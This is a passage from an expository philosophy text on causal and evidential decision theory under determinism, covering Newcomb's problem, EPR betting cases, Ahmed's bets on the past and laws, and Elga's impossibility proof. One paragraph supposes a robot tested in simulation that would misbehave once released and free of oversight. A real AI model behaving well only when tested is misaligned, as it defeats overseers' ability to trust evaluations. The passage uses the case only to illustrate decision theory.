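For Nixon, the probability that his clothes will be ready is high if he decides to press the button and low if he doesn't. The probability that it rained yesterday is close to 1 either way, because M includes the puddles and this morning's newspapers. In effect, the visible present screens off his decision from the visible past, so we don't have to conclude that he controls yesterday's weather. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) likewise assumes that the low-entropy early universe is the main source of our sense that the past is fixed and the future open.

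The microscopic past isn't fixed in this way. *Strong Determinism* (2022) explains that Loewer accepts that if you had acted differently, the world's earlier microscopic state would have been different. He uses this to answer the argument that determinism rules out freedom. He says you have no influence over the laws but do have some influence over the past, though only at the microscopic level. This answer faces a problem if strong determinism is true, meaning that the laws permit only one complete history of the universe, because you could then influence the past only by influencing the laws.

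In ordinary life, the visible world, M in Loewer's formula, leaves both of your options open, but a perfect predictor changes this. In Newcomb's problem, M includes the money, since banknotes count as visible even inside a closed box. If the predictor is fallible, either decision is compatible with M, and the box is equally likely to be full whichever you choose, so you should take both boxes. If the predictor can't be wrong, only one decision is compatible with what is in the box. The other has zero probability given M, and the formula gives no answer without a further rule.

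Frisch accepts that Loewer's tree would explain why tiny decisions affect only the visible future. He doubts that it extends to larger events. Suppose a billiard ball is resting in a pocket. If it hadn't rolled in a second ago, would that mean that the cue ball hadn't struck it earlier? Let M now be the present scene, C the supposition that the ball didn't roll in, and E the claim that nothing struck it. Loewer needs the probability of E to be tiny even when we suppose C. But all we can derive is

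P(E | C, M) ≤ P(E | M) / P(C | M)

If P(E | M) is one in a million and P(C | M) is one in a thousand, the left-hand side is at most one in a thousand, which is small enough. But the present scene also rules out C almost completely, since the ball is in the pocket. If P(C | M) is also one in a million, the upper limit is 1, which is true of any probability. The argument works only if the present fixes the distant past much more firmly than the recent past, and Frisch thinks the reverse is true.

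Loewer proposed starting with decisions and extending the asymmetry from them to other events. Frisch asks why microscopic decisions, rather than visible actions such as moving a hand, should be the source of our idea of causal dependence. His question matters less for decision theory, which is about decisions, but the account still depends on decisions being microscopic events, which is a substantial claim about the brain.

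He also questions where the tree comes from. The past hypothesis specifies only that the universe began in some low-entropy state, not which one. Perhaps some microscopic states that look just like the present came from a different beginning. The tree also doesn't explain records. We know from a few surviving texts that Caesar died on the Ides of March, whereas Loewer's account at best implies that the whole visible present fixes the whole visible past.

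Nixon doesn't control yesterday's weather, but nobody has yet fully derived his lack of control from physics. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) similarly concludes of Albert and Loewer's larger project that the past hypothesis supports the second law of thermodynamics, but that whether it can also explain records, influence and counterfactuals is still an open question.

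### Causal graphs from reversible laws

It is easier to prove things about a model universe than about the real one. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, studies a class of models whose exact laws are deterministic and reversible. In a simple version, a system has a visible state and an endless row of hidden digits. At each step, the row shifts by one place, and the digit that arrives at the front determines how the visible state changes.

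If the digits start out random, the changes look random to someone who sees only the visible state. When the model runs forwards, each new digit is unrelated to anything visible so far, but when it runs backwards, the digits have already affected the visible state, so events seem coordinated to get back to where they began. Ebtekar proves that the visible probabilities fit a causal graph whose arrows all point away from the special starting condition. The models therefore have a direction of causation that isn't in their basic laws.

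He explains where interventions come from using two systems that develop separately, except that the first affects the second once. If you model only the second system, this effect looks like an intervention from outside. Within the second system, only states after the contact can carry information about it. If you are the first system and the washing machine is the second, it makes sense to treat the machine's future as depending on you and its past as fixed.

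Ebtekar then suggests that natural selection would favour creatures that reason in this way. A creature that imagines the result of each available act and chooses the best will tend to outlive its rivals. This holds even though its choice is determined, because it still has to consider the alternatives to make that choice. He admits that the argument isn't rigorous enough to establish this in general.

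He also thinks there may be important exceptions, which he takes from Yudkowsky and Soares's work on Newcomb-like problems. Suppose engineers test a robot in a simulation and release it only if it behaves well there. If the simulation is good enough, a robot that would misbehave once free will also misbehave in the test, so it will never be released. The simplest causal model might then have an arrow from the robot's later behaviour back to its release. The test selects for robots that behave as if their later choices controlled its result. A robot that followed CDT would not reason this way once it knew it was free.

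Ebtekar proposes judging decision theories mainly by how well and how simply they predict the winners of evolution. A causalist can reply that the engineers, like Newcomb's predictor, are rewarding irrationality, and that what survives need not be rational. But the argument offers an explanation of why CDT seems so natural. Our ancestors rarely met anyone who had read their microscopic state and set up a payoff based on it, so they lost nothing by ignoring it.

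### Can you bring about the past?

If we ignore the past only because we usually lose nothing by doing so, perhaps trying to affect it isn't absurd. Michael Dummett defended a version of this idea in his 1964 paper "Bringing About the Past". He imagined a tribe whose young men prove their courage by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt ends on the fourth.

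You might tell Dummett's dancing chief that the young men have already been brave or cowardly, so it is pointless to go on dancing. Dummett answers that a similar argument would show it is pointless to take cover in an air raid, because you will either be killed or you won't. If we reject the argument about the future, we need a better reason to accept it about the past.

A better challenge is to wait until the men come home and are reported to have been cowards, then ask the chief to dance. If he dances and the men really were cowards, dancing doesn't guarantee bravery. If he tries to dance but something always stops him, dancing isn't fully up to him, and the men's bravery seems to be what makes it possible. If he dances and the report always turns out to be wrong, he has reason to doubt that he can find out what the men did independently of whether he means to dance.

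Dummett concluded that the chief can't believe all three of these claims: that dancing goes with earlier bravery, that he can dance whenever he likes, and that he can find out whether the men were brave whatever he intends to do. Most of us never question the last two, so we don't think we can affect the past. But someone could coherently give up the third in a particular case.

This fits the cases in this debate well. Newcomb's predictor hides the money, so you can't check it before you choose. If the boxes were transparent, someone contrary could defy any forecast, as the chief could by dancing after hearing bad news. Yesterday's exact microscopic state is even better hidden, since nobody could measure it all and work out what you will do. Our ignorance of the molecules helps make them irrelevant in ordinary life, and it also protects from Dummett's challenge the claim that we settle them.

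Huw Price goes further and argues that we should understand causation itself from an agent's standpoint. *Causal Decision Theory is false* discusses the theory he developed with Peter Menzies in 1993, on which causes are the means by which we control things. One event depends causally on another if the two would still be correlated supposing a free agent could directly manipulate the second. A storm doesn't depend causally on a barometer reading, because the correlation disappears when you push the needle. The correlation between your choice and a perfect predictor's forecast seems to survive. If so, your choice causes the forecast, and under CDT you should take one box.

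The theory therefore turns a dispute about rationality into a dispute about the word "cause". Ahmed thinks it stretches the word too far. If determinism is true, the theory implies that every human act causes all the past events that determined it, even though other kinds of event don't affect their own causes. He argues that our everyday concept of causation also reflects our need to explain things, make predictions and trace continuous processes. He admits that ruling out a theory on these grounds is somewhat dogmatic, and he has no further objection to someone who accepts that our acts cause those past events.

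Price also thinks the direction of causation depends on our perspective as deliberators. He suggests that if entropy were falling in some region of the universe, intelligent creatures there would experience time in the opposite direction to us, and causation would run in that direction for them. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) argues that a world in which entropy falls would have no causal relations at all. If causes make a difference, it must be possible to change a cause a little and see what happens to the effect. But as with Elga's uncooking egg, any realistic change would destroy the coordination that makes entropy fall, so there would no longer be a world of that kind in which to look for the effect. Price could reply that creatures inside such a world would see the changes from the other end of time, so the disagreement depends partly on whose perspective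 counts.

### A test from quantum physics

Nobody can scan yesterday's complete state, but some laboratory experiments produce correlations that are hard to explain by ordinary causes. They are called EPR correlations, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who discussed a case of this kind in 1935. In one version, a source sends two particles in opposite directions, each towards a detector that has three settings and shows "up" or "down". The results are always opposite when both detectors have the same setting, but they are opposite in only a quarter of the runs when the settings are 120 degrees apart.

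The obvious explanation for the perfect match is that the particles leave the source with lists of instructions, but unless the lists depend on the settings, they can't give opposite results in as few as a quarter of the runs with different settings. The first particle's list might be "up for setting 1, up for setting 2, down for setting 3", and the other particle would have the reverse. Each list has three entries but only two possible results, so at least two entries must be the same. For any list, the particles will therefore give opposite results for at least one of the three pairs of different settings. Choosing a pair at random should then give opposite results in at least a third of the runs.

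Some part of this explanation must be wrong. Perhaps there are no lists, perhaps one detector affects the other particle faster than light, or perhaps the lists match the settings that the experimenters will choose later. On Price and Menzies's theory, the correlation between the later setting and the particles' earlier state counts as backward causation, because it remains when we suppose that the experimenter freely controls the setting.

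But suppose you think there are lists, that they match the later settings, and that your choice of settings doesn't cause them. CDT then conflicts with the experimental record on a simple bet. You choose two different settings, and a ticket costing 30 cents pays $1 if the results are opposite. Under CDT, you hold the list fixed while you compare your three options. You would win on at least one of them whatever the list, so your three probabilities of winning add up to at least 1, and the highest must be at least a third. The ticket for that option is then worth at least 33 cents under CDT, so you should buy it. But whichever settings you choose, you will win only a quarter of the time and lose an average of 5 cents a ticket. Under EDT, you use the observed frequency, so you should not buy.

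Ahmed and Caulton (2014) claim in *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations* that, under three of eight possible hypotheses about the experiment, there are realistic decision problems in which CDT conflicts with both EDT and the statistics. Anyone who fully accepts one of these three hypotheses therefore has strong reasons to reject CDT. They extend the argument to anyone who gives at least one of the three a probability above zero.

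The simple bet shows how so small a probability could matter. Suppose you give only a 1% chance to the hypothesis about the lists, and otherwise think that every choice wins a quarter of the time. If the ticket pays $1,000,000, CDT values the best one at no less than

0.99 × $250,000 + 0.01 × $333,333 = $250,833

It therefore recommends buying at $250,500, although such tickets have paid $250,000 on average. If the probability were lower, the seller would just have to set the price closer to $250,000.

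This is a more realistic challenge than Newcomb's problem, because physicists can run the experiment and nobody has to predict a human choice. The detectors magnify a microscopic state into a visible result, and the ticket makes that result worth money. But a causalist can meet the challenge by accepting Price's view of the correlation, on which her choice of settings causes the earlier list. Under CDT she then no longer holds the list fixed, so she declines the ticket, but she has to believe that causes can act backwards in time.

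Ahmed and Caulton also concede that no version of the Many Worlds interpretation produces the conflict. In that interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. A natural explanation is that CDT then has no single list of results to hold fixed.

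## Check what can be held fixed when the past determines the act

In a 2010 draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed showed how a determinist can bet on a hidden state of the world without quantum detectors. He later included the case in his book.

### Betting on the Past

Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition, X, written on it. Suzie has to take one of two bets on X, by raising her hand for Bet 1 or lowering it for Bet 2. Billy tells her that X is the proposition that the state of the world in the remote past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she takes Bet 2.

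| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise your hand) | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower your hand) | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie is a soft determinist, though she doesn't yet know which bet the past and the laws have fixed.

X is about the remote past (Ahmed picks Christmas Day, 10 million BC), so nothing she does now affects whether it is true. If it is true, Bet 1 wins her $10 instead of $1. If it is false, Bet 1 costs her $1 instead of $10. Write p for her probability that X is true. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives CDT's sums:

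U(Bet 1) = p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = p × $11 − $1

U(Bet 2) = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = p × $11 − $10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is, so CDT recommends it.

But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past and the laws determined that she would, so X is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past and the laws determined that, so X is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she moves her hand. Kment compares Bet 1 to a bet that you are not taking that very bet. Billy could repeat the offer every day and collect a dollar each time from anyone who follows CDT. EDT recommends Bet 2, because X has a probability of 0 given Bet 1 and 1 given Bet 2.

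Two of the table's cells, the $10 win and the $10 loss, can't come about if determinism is true. One might object that they should be deleted, so that Bet 1 loses $1, Bet 2 wins $1, and CDT favors Bet 2. Ahmed answers that CDT doesn't allow this deletion. Until she decides, Suzie gives some probability to taking Bet 2, and therefore to X. Since she can't influence X, CDT keeps that probability the same when she supposes that she takes Bet 1, which gives the $10 win some weight. A causalist who deleted the impossible cells here would also have to delete them when an infallible predictor fills Newcomb's boxes, and so would have to take one box.

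### Why the bet is on the past alone

Billy's offer needs careful wording. Ahmed first defined X as the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, points out that Suzie may control whether this is true. It is true only if she takes Bet 2, so she can make it false by taking Bet 1. CDT would then recommend Bet 2, and Ahmed would have no counterexample.

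His precise version avoids this. X is the claim that the world was, on that Christmas Day, in one of the states that would lead, under our actual laws, to Suzie's lowering her hand now. Whether X is true in an imagined world therefore depends only on that world's state on that day, even if the world later breaks our laws. For example, if our laws guarantee that Suzie lowers her hand whenever a certain electron was in a certain state on that day, then X is true in every world where the electron was in that state, including worlds where a small miracle makes her raise her hand and worlds where she was never born.

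X is worded so that in the actual world, where nothing breaks the laws, it is true exactly when she lowers her hand. Under CDT, we evaluate her doing something else by supposing a small miracle just before the act and holding the remote past fixed, so X's truth value doesn't change.

Schwarz thinks the word "actual" can still mislead. Consider a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. It seems you can't lose. But suppose "actually" picks out one particular world, the one where you take this bet. If you had bet against the proposition, something would have been different, so you would have won. CDT then appears to recommend betting against a truism, but only because we have switched between two readings of the sentence. Schwarz would prefer to name a particular system of laws and list the past states that lead, under that system, to a lowered hand.

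Schwarz also asks how Billy would settle the bet. Nobody can measure the state of the world ten million years ago, so Billy would presumably look at Suzie's hand and infer the past state from it. Her winnings would then depend on her hand, which she controls, and CDT would recommend Bet 2 after all. The case tests CDT only if what she cares about depends on the past state itself. Schwarz therefore replaces the bets with a case where you strongly want the past to have been one that leads to a lowered hand, but you also like raising your hand. To him this looks just like Newcomb's problem, and his intuitions weakly favour raising your hand.

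Newcomb's problem needs a predictor who foresees your choice and acts on the forecast. Ahmed's case doesn't, because determinism already ties the past state to the act. Ahmed thinks this makes his case harder to dismiss, because a causalist can reject an infallible predictor as science fiction that no sensible person would believe in, but many sensible people are soft determinists. He adds that many philosophers take both boxes even when the predictor can't be wrong, whereas everyone he asked about the bets, in seminars and in pubs, chose Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must somehow recommend it too.

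That poll was informal, and if Schwarz is right, some respondents may have pictured Billy looking at their hands. Philosophers who have studied the precise version disagree. Kment sides with Ahmed. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem but would also take the bet that is sure to win, because he thinks the cases differ in important ways.

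Giving up determinism doesn't make the problem disappear. Ahmed describes a version with chancy laws, which make some past state Q 80% likely if Suzie lowers her hand and 20% likely if she raises it. Raising wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if it didn't, while lowering wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if it didn't. Raising is $2 better either way, so CDT recommends it. Yet people who raise their hands can expect

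0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20

and people who lower them can expect

0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20

A causalist will find this version less troubling, because nobody is certain to lose and she already accepts lower average winnings in Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed argues that CDT goes wrong by ranking Bet 1 by how it does across a range of nearby possible worlds, when Suzie should care how it does in the actual one. He compares this to a bet on tennis. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If their next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal, because the narrower class of matches is the relevant one. Ahmed also observes that, among the worlds CDT considers, Bet 1 wins only in those where a law of nature is broken. If Suzie is going to take Bet 2, then X is true, and the nearest world where she takes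 Bet 1 has the same past and a broken law. She wins $10 there. If she is going to take Bet 1, the nearest such world is the actual one, where no law is broken and she loses $1. Taking Bet 1 is therefore like staking $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail, when she is certain that they won't.

A causalist can reply, as she did about the copies, that she doesn't expect the miracle to happen and uses it only to say what an act would bring about. This reply is reasonable unless she is betting on the laws themselves.

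### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed's companion case, from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), concerns whether the laws are true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present it as a story about a scientist. You are finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Your arguments and experiments all support L, and you are very confident that it is true. You have only the conclusion left to write, where you can endorse L or deny it. You care only about being right.

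You should clearly endorse L, but CDT recommends denying it when it uses small miracles. If L is true and you are going to endorse it, then had you denied it instead, a small miracle would have made L false and your denial correct. If L is true and you are going to deny it, then had you endorsed it, a miracle would have made L false and you would still have been wrong. If L is already false, it stays false in nearly every case, whatever you write.

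Say you are 90% confident in L and think yourself equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true:

| How things are | Probability | If you endorsed L | If you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will endorse it | 0.45 | Right | Right |
| L is true and you will deny it | 0.45 | Wrong | Wrong |
| L is false | 0.10 | Wrong | Right |

If being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0, CDT assigns a value of 0.45 to endorsing L and 0.55 to denying it. Even if you are 99% confident in L, denying it has the higher value, 0.505 against 0.495. The gap always equals the probability that L is false, so CDT ranks the two options equally only if you are certain of L.

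In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines explaining yourself to a colleague who asks whether you accept L, given all the evidence. You would have to say that you do, but that L would have been false if you had endorsed it, so you were going to be wrong either way. You might add that your colleague, who endorsed L, should thank you, because her statement would have been false if you had joined her.

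The philosopher Cian Dorr noticed that the small-miracle reading of counterfactuals also gives strange results outside decision theory. In his example, which McNamara retells, Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true, and he is debating Nancy, who believes it has isolated exceptions. Nobody has given Frank a glass of water. This reading implies that if somebody had, a law would have been broken and Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake, which nobody would accept.

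This case is more damaging to CDT than the bets on the past. Schwarz, who would side with CDT about the past, thinks it's clear that you should endorse L, and calls Betting on the Laws the real challenge. Causalists also lose their usual defence here. In Newcomb's problem, they say that people shouldn't choose as if they could influence something they can't. You can't influence the laws of nature either, yet CDT recommends denying L because L would have been false if you had endorsed it.

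Williamson and Sandgren point out that CDT's other formula seems to give the right answer. If the dependency hypotheses are "L is true" and "L is false", endorsing is worth 0.9 and denying 0.1. The two formulas are supposed to express the same theory, but they give different answers because these hypotheses keep L true when you suppose a different act, and the small miracle doesn't.

### The past and the laws can't both stay fixed

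Schwarz traces both cases to the difficulty we met with Nixon's washing machine. The past and the laws are both outside your causal influence, but together they entail your act, so CDT can't hold both fixed while the act varies. You may have no influence over either of two facts and still decide, by your act, something they jointly entail.

Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary gives the right answer in Betting on the Laws, but Schwarz shows that it gives the wrong one in a mirror-image case. Suppose you have excellent evidence, perhaps because God told you, that the early universe was in a state that leads, under L, to your lowering your arm. You have to signal whether you accept this claim, by lowering your arm for yes or raising it for no. You should signal yes. But if the laws are held fixed, then if you had raised your arm, the early universe would have been different, and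 "no" would have been true. In worlds governed by deterministic laws, raising your arm therefore never does worse than lowering it and sometimes does better, so CDT would recommend raising it and denying a claim you have every reason to believe. Kment gives a betting version, with the same payoffs as Suzie's, in which an agent who holds the laws fixed is certain to lose $1.

Schwarz then combines the two questions. You have strong evidence both for L and for the claim about the early universe, and you have to accept or reject them together. You accept them by lowering your arm, which they jointly entail you will do, and reject them by raising it, which is logically incompatible with both being true. On any supposition that you raise your arm, rejecting them is therefore correct, while accepting them could be a mistake, because you are not completely certain of them. EDT also recommends rejecting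 them. An evidentialist can accept this result more easily than a causalist, since anyone who did reject the two claims would be right. Still, it is odd advice for someone who is almost sure that both are true.

If we hold everything fixed, we again face the contradictory outcomes that have no sensible value. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Solomon argues that the reasoning for taking both of Newcomb's boxes still gives these outcomes some probability. We then have to multiply that probability by a value that doesn't exist.

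### Supposition functions

Arguments like these each apply only to particular versions of CDT, so they leave open the possibility that a version nobody has thought of yet gives the right answer in every case. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a very wide class can do this.

The theories in this class value an act by supposing that you do it and averaging over the ways things might then be. A supposition function takes your probabilities, P, and an act, A, and returns the probabilities you use on the supposition that you do A. Call these P_A. Elga asks only that they obey the ordinary laws of probability and that P_A(A) = 1. The value of the act is then

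U(A) = Σ P_A(w) × v(w)

where w is a possible world and v(w) is how good that world is for you.

EDT and CDT differ only in how they get from P to P_A. For any proposition X:

EDT: P_A(X) = P(X | A)

CDT with counterfactuals: P_A(X) = P(if I did A, X would be true)

CDT with dependency hypotheses: P_A(X) = Σ P(K) × P(X | A and K)

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. If you don't know how much money you have and learn that you own a Rolex, you should think it more likely that you are rich. But if you suppose that you buy one, you should think it less likely, because Rolexes are expensive.

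### Elga's two cases

Let D be the claim that some particular deterministic laws hold without exception. In Elga's version of Betting on the Laws, you think D is more likely than not, and you raise your hand to endorse it or keep your hand down to deny it. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0. Elga concludes that you should raise your hand.

His other case, Newcomb on the Past, has the same two acts and the same probabilities, but you want different things. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You greatly want H to be true, which is worth M to you, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T:

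| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, this table is the same as Newcomb's, with H in place of the full box. You have no influence over 1900, and keeping your hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. Anyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes for that reason has the same reason to say that you should keep your hand down. Schwarz's objections to Suzie's bet don't apply to H, because H specifies the laws it relies on and is only about 1900.

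### The proof

If D is true and you raise your hand, then the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads, under D, to your raising it, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false. Any other combination with D true is impossible, so it has zero probability under any supposition.

Say a theory keeps the probability of D at 0.9 whichever act you suppose, as anyone who thinks their hand doesn't affect the laws would want. If you suppose that you raise your hand, H is true whenever D is, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. If you suppose that you keep it down, H is false whenever D is true, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. Raising your hand in Newcomb on the Past is then worth at least $900,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000. The theory therefore recommends raising it, which amounts to taking one box.

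Suppose instead that a theory keeps the probability of H at, say, 0.5 under both acts. If you suppose that you raise your hand, D can't be more likely than H, so its probability is at most 0.5. If you suppose that you keep your hand down, D can't be more likely than not-H, so its probability is again at most 0.5. Endorsing D is therefore worth at most 0.5, and denying it at least 0.5, however confident you were in D.

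Elga's proof shows that no theory in between does better. Use a letter for each probability that might be above zero:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1, and no letter is negative.

In Betting on the Laws, raising your hand is right if D is true, which has probability a in the top row. Keeping it down is right if D is false, which has probability d + f in the bottom row. The theory recommends raising your hand only if

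a > d + f

In Newcomb on the Past, raising your hand gets you M if H is true, which has probability a + b. Keeping it down gets you M with probability d, and T for certain. The theory recommends keeping it down only if

M × (a + b) < M × d + T

and so only if

a + b − d < T / M

The argument for taking two boxes doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. It should hold when T is a thousandth of M, or a billionth, or any smaller fraction. None of the letters depends on M or T, so a + b − d has to be smaller than every positive number, and therefore

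a + b ≤ d

This means that a is at most d − b. But a is also greater than d + f. So d + f is less than d − b, which gives

f + b < 0

That is impossible, because neither f nor b is negative.

A theory that endorses D must make H more likely when you suppose that you raise your hand than when you suppose that you don't, but a theory that recommends taking two boxes whatever the prizes must not do that.

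We can check this against EDT and small-miracle CDT. Suppose again that you are 90% confident in D, that you are equally likely to raise your hand or not, whether or not D is true, and that if D is false, H is as likely as not, whichever you do:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, raise | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| EDT, keep down | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
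| CDT, raise | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| CDT, keep down | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

EDT values endorsing D at 0.90 and denying it at 0.10, so it gives the right answer about the laws. But in Newcomb on the Past it values raising your hand at $950,000 and keeping it down at $51,000, so it recommends taking one box. CDT values the same two acts at $500,000 and $501,000, so it recommends taking two. But CDT's supposition moves half of D's probability to worlds with a miracle, so it values endorsing D at 0.45 and denying it at 0.55.

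### What the proof rules out

Elga has shown that no single supposition function can give both verdicts for an agent who starts with the same probabilities in the two cases and thinks D more likely than not. Three claims therefore can't all be true. The first is that Betting on the Laws can arise and that you should endorse D when it does. The second is that Newcomb on the Past can arise and that you should keep your hand down when it does. The third is that some theory that uses a supposition function, perhaps one nobody has formulated, gives correct verdicts in all cases of both kinds.

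The proof doesn't establish which of these claims is false. An evidentialist readily gives up the claim about Newcomb on the Past, and a causalist who relies on small miracles has to give up the claim about the laws. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three appealing and doesn't choose which to reject.

The proof also doesn't apply to every theory that could be called causal. It doesn't cover a theory that calculates the value of an act in some other way, or one that supposes acts differently in different decisions. It covers a theory based on dependency hypotheses only if those hypotheses always lead to the same supposition function. Fusco points out that the proof also assumes that the impossible combinations keep a probability of zero even under a causalist's supposition, and that the agent evaluates her acts in both cases from the same starting probabilities. Elga notes that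 this last assumption gives the agent the same beliefs in both cases even though she wants different things, so in at least one case she must be ignorant or mistaken about what she wants. He suggests leaving her beliefs about her own values out of the model, which avoids this problem and doesn't affect the algebra.

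## Choose among the repairs for deterministic cases

Most causalists want to keep taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but few want to lose a dollar to Billy or deny a law of nature they believe in. Elga's proof applies to theories that use the same method of supposing an act in every case. A causalist who wants the popular answer in all of these cases therefore has to build a different kind of theory or find a fault in one of the cases.

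### Deny that there is a decision

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, the philosopher James Joyce replied that if the past and the laws allow Suzie only one bet, she couldn't have taken the other and so couldn't have done better. He concluded that the case doesn't test a theory about what she should do. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson find a similar argument in Jordan Howard Sobel's work from 1988. Sobel held that someone facing an infallible predictor can't consistently think that both acts are open to her.

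Sobel's version is too strong, because it implies that anyone certain of determinism never faces a decision. Joyce avoids this by making the result depend on which states you use to describe the problem. If you are wondering whether to take an umbrella, the states "rain" and "no rain" leave both acts open, even in a deterministic world. The decision disappears only if you use states such as "rain, and the laws determine that you take an umbrella". Suzie has to use states of this kind, because her winnings depend on a claim that settles which bet she takes. Joyce therefore calls her deliberation "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

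If Suzie has some doubt about determinism, she may still have something to decide. According to Kment, Joyce advises her to consider only what happens if the deterministic laws are false, because she really has a choice only in that case. Bet 1 is then better whether X is true or false, so she takes Bet 1, as ordinary CDT recommends.

Kment objects with an example in which you bet on whether determinism is true, and you are almost certain that it is. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If only the indeterministic case counts, you should bet against determinism to win the dollar, which is absurd. Joyce could answer that "determinism is true" doesn't by itself settle which bet you take, so this is a genuine decision and both cases count. But then he needs to explain when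 a case should be ignored. Without that explanation, his view of Betting on the Laws is also unclear. L alone doesn't settle which act you choose, which favours endorsing L, but if you ignore the case where L is true, you should deny it.

Sandgren and Williamson describe a case in which you have a real choice but still have to ignore some of the table:

| | P is true (rules out A) | Q is true (rules out B) | R is true (rules out C) |
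|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts are open whichever column is true. It would be foolish to take A to get the 100, however confident you are in P, because P rules A out. Joyce's reply sorts whole problems into decisions and non-decisions, but the trouble here is with individual cells, such as the impossible combination of A and P.

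Sandgren and Williamson also ask why caring about a deterministic claim should stop you from choosing. A soft determinist who takes an umbrella still says that she chose to take it. Suzie doesn't know which bet the past has fixed, so she can deliberate about both in the same way.

### Leave out the pairings that the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, Selective CDT, works on the cells. You begin by crossing out every pairing of an act and a state that you are certain would break the actual laws. For each act, you then divide all the probability among the states that remain, in proportion to what they had before. Finally, you calculate as in CDT:

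U(A) = Σ P(K | not-D) × u(A, K)

D is the claim that one of the states crossed out for act A is true. In the table above, A is now worth 0, and B and C are worth 10 each. Suzie can take Bet 1 only if X is false, so it is worth −$1. She can take Bet 2 only if X is true, so it is worth $1, and she takes it.

The rule makes a large difference when the excluded outcome is attractive. Suppose Simone can bet on a claim about the past, H, which she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she refuses the bet. Under CDT, the bet's expected value using her initial probabilities is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Under Selective CDT, its value is −$10, because taking the bet and winning the car would violate the laws of nature.

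Sandgren and Williamson insist that this isn't EDT, although it looks like it. They exclude an outcome because trying to bring it about is futile, not because the act is bad news. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes and finding the million is unlikely but breaks no law, so all four outcomes stay and you take both boxes. Ahmed has claimed that any theory worth calling causal must give some weight to worlds you know aren't actual. They answer that counterfactuals belong in the calculation of expected value, and that a causalist may first use what she knows about the actual world to decide which outcomes to include in that calculation.

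Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge that a pairing breaks the laws, but they don't choose between the three. Requiring high confidence means choosing a threshold. If certainty is required, Suzie takes Bet 2 when she is certain but Bet 1 when she is 99% sure. They defend the certainty requirement by pointing out that a drop from certainty to 99% can turn something impossible into something unlikely.

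Ahmed makes the same point with Newcomb's problem. You can describe a 99% accurate predictor as a lottery with a 99% chance of a predictor who is certain to be right and a 1% chance of one who is certain to be wrong. If you crossed out the impossible cells for each predictor, you would take one box. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is certain to be right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because it doesn't specify what each act would get you.

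Kment has a more damaging case, which adds a coin to Suzie's bet. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. You win $1 if you raise your hand and either X is true or the coin landed heads, or if you lower your hand and X is true and the coin landed tails. Given determinism, X is false if you raise your hand, so you win only with heads, 40% of the time. If you lower it, X is true and you win with tails, 60% of the time, so lowering it is the better bet.

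But each act could lawfully lead to either winning or losing, so Kment finds no outcome for Selective CDT to leave out. With p as your probability for X, the sums are CDT's:

U(raise) = p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.6p + 0.4

U(lower) = 0.6p

Raising your hand comes out 40 cents better whatever p is. Dividing the states by both X and the coin would help, because we could then cross out the cells where X is true and you raise your hand, or X is false and you lower it. But Sandgren and Williamson define states only by what each act would get you, so "X is true and heads" and "X is false and heads" count as the same state. Their theory probably needs finer states and a reason for choosing them.

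### Keep the laws true whatever you do

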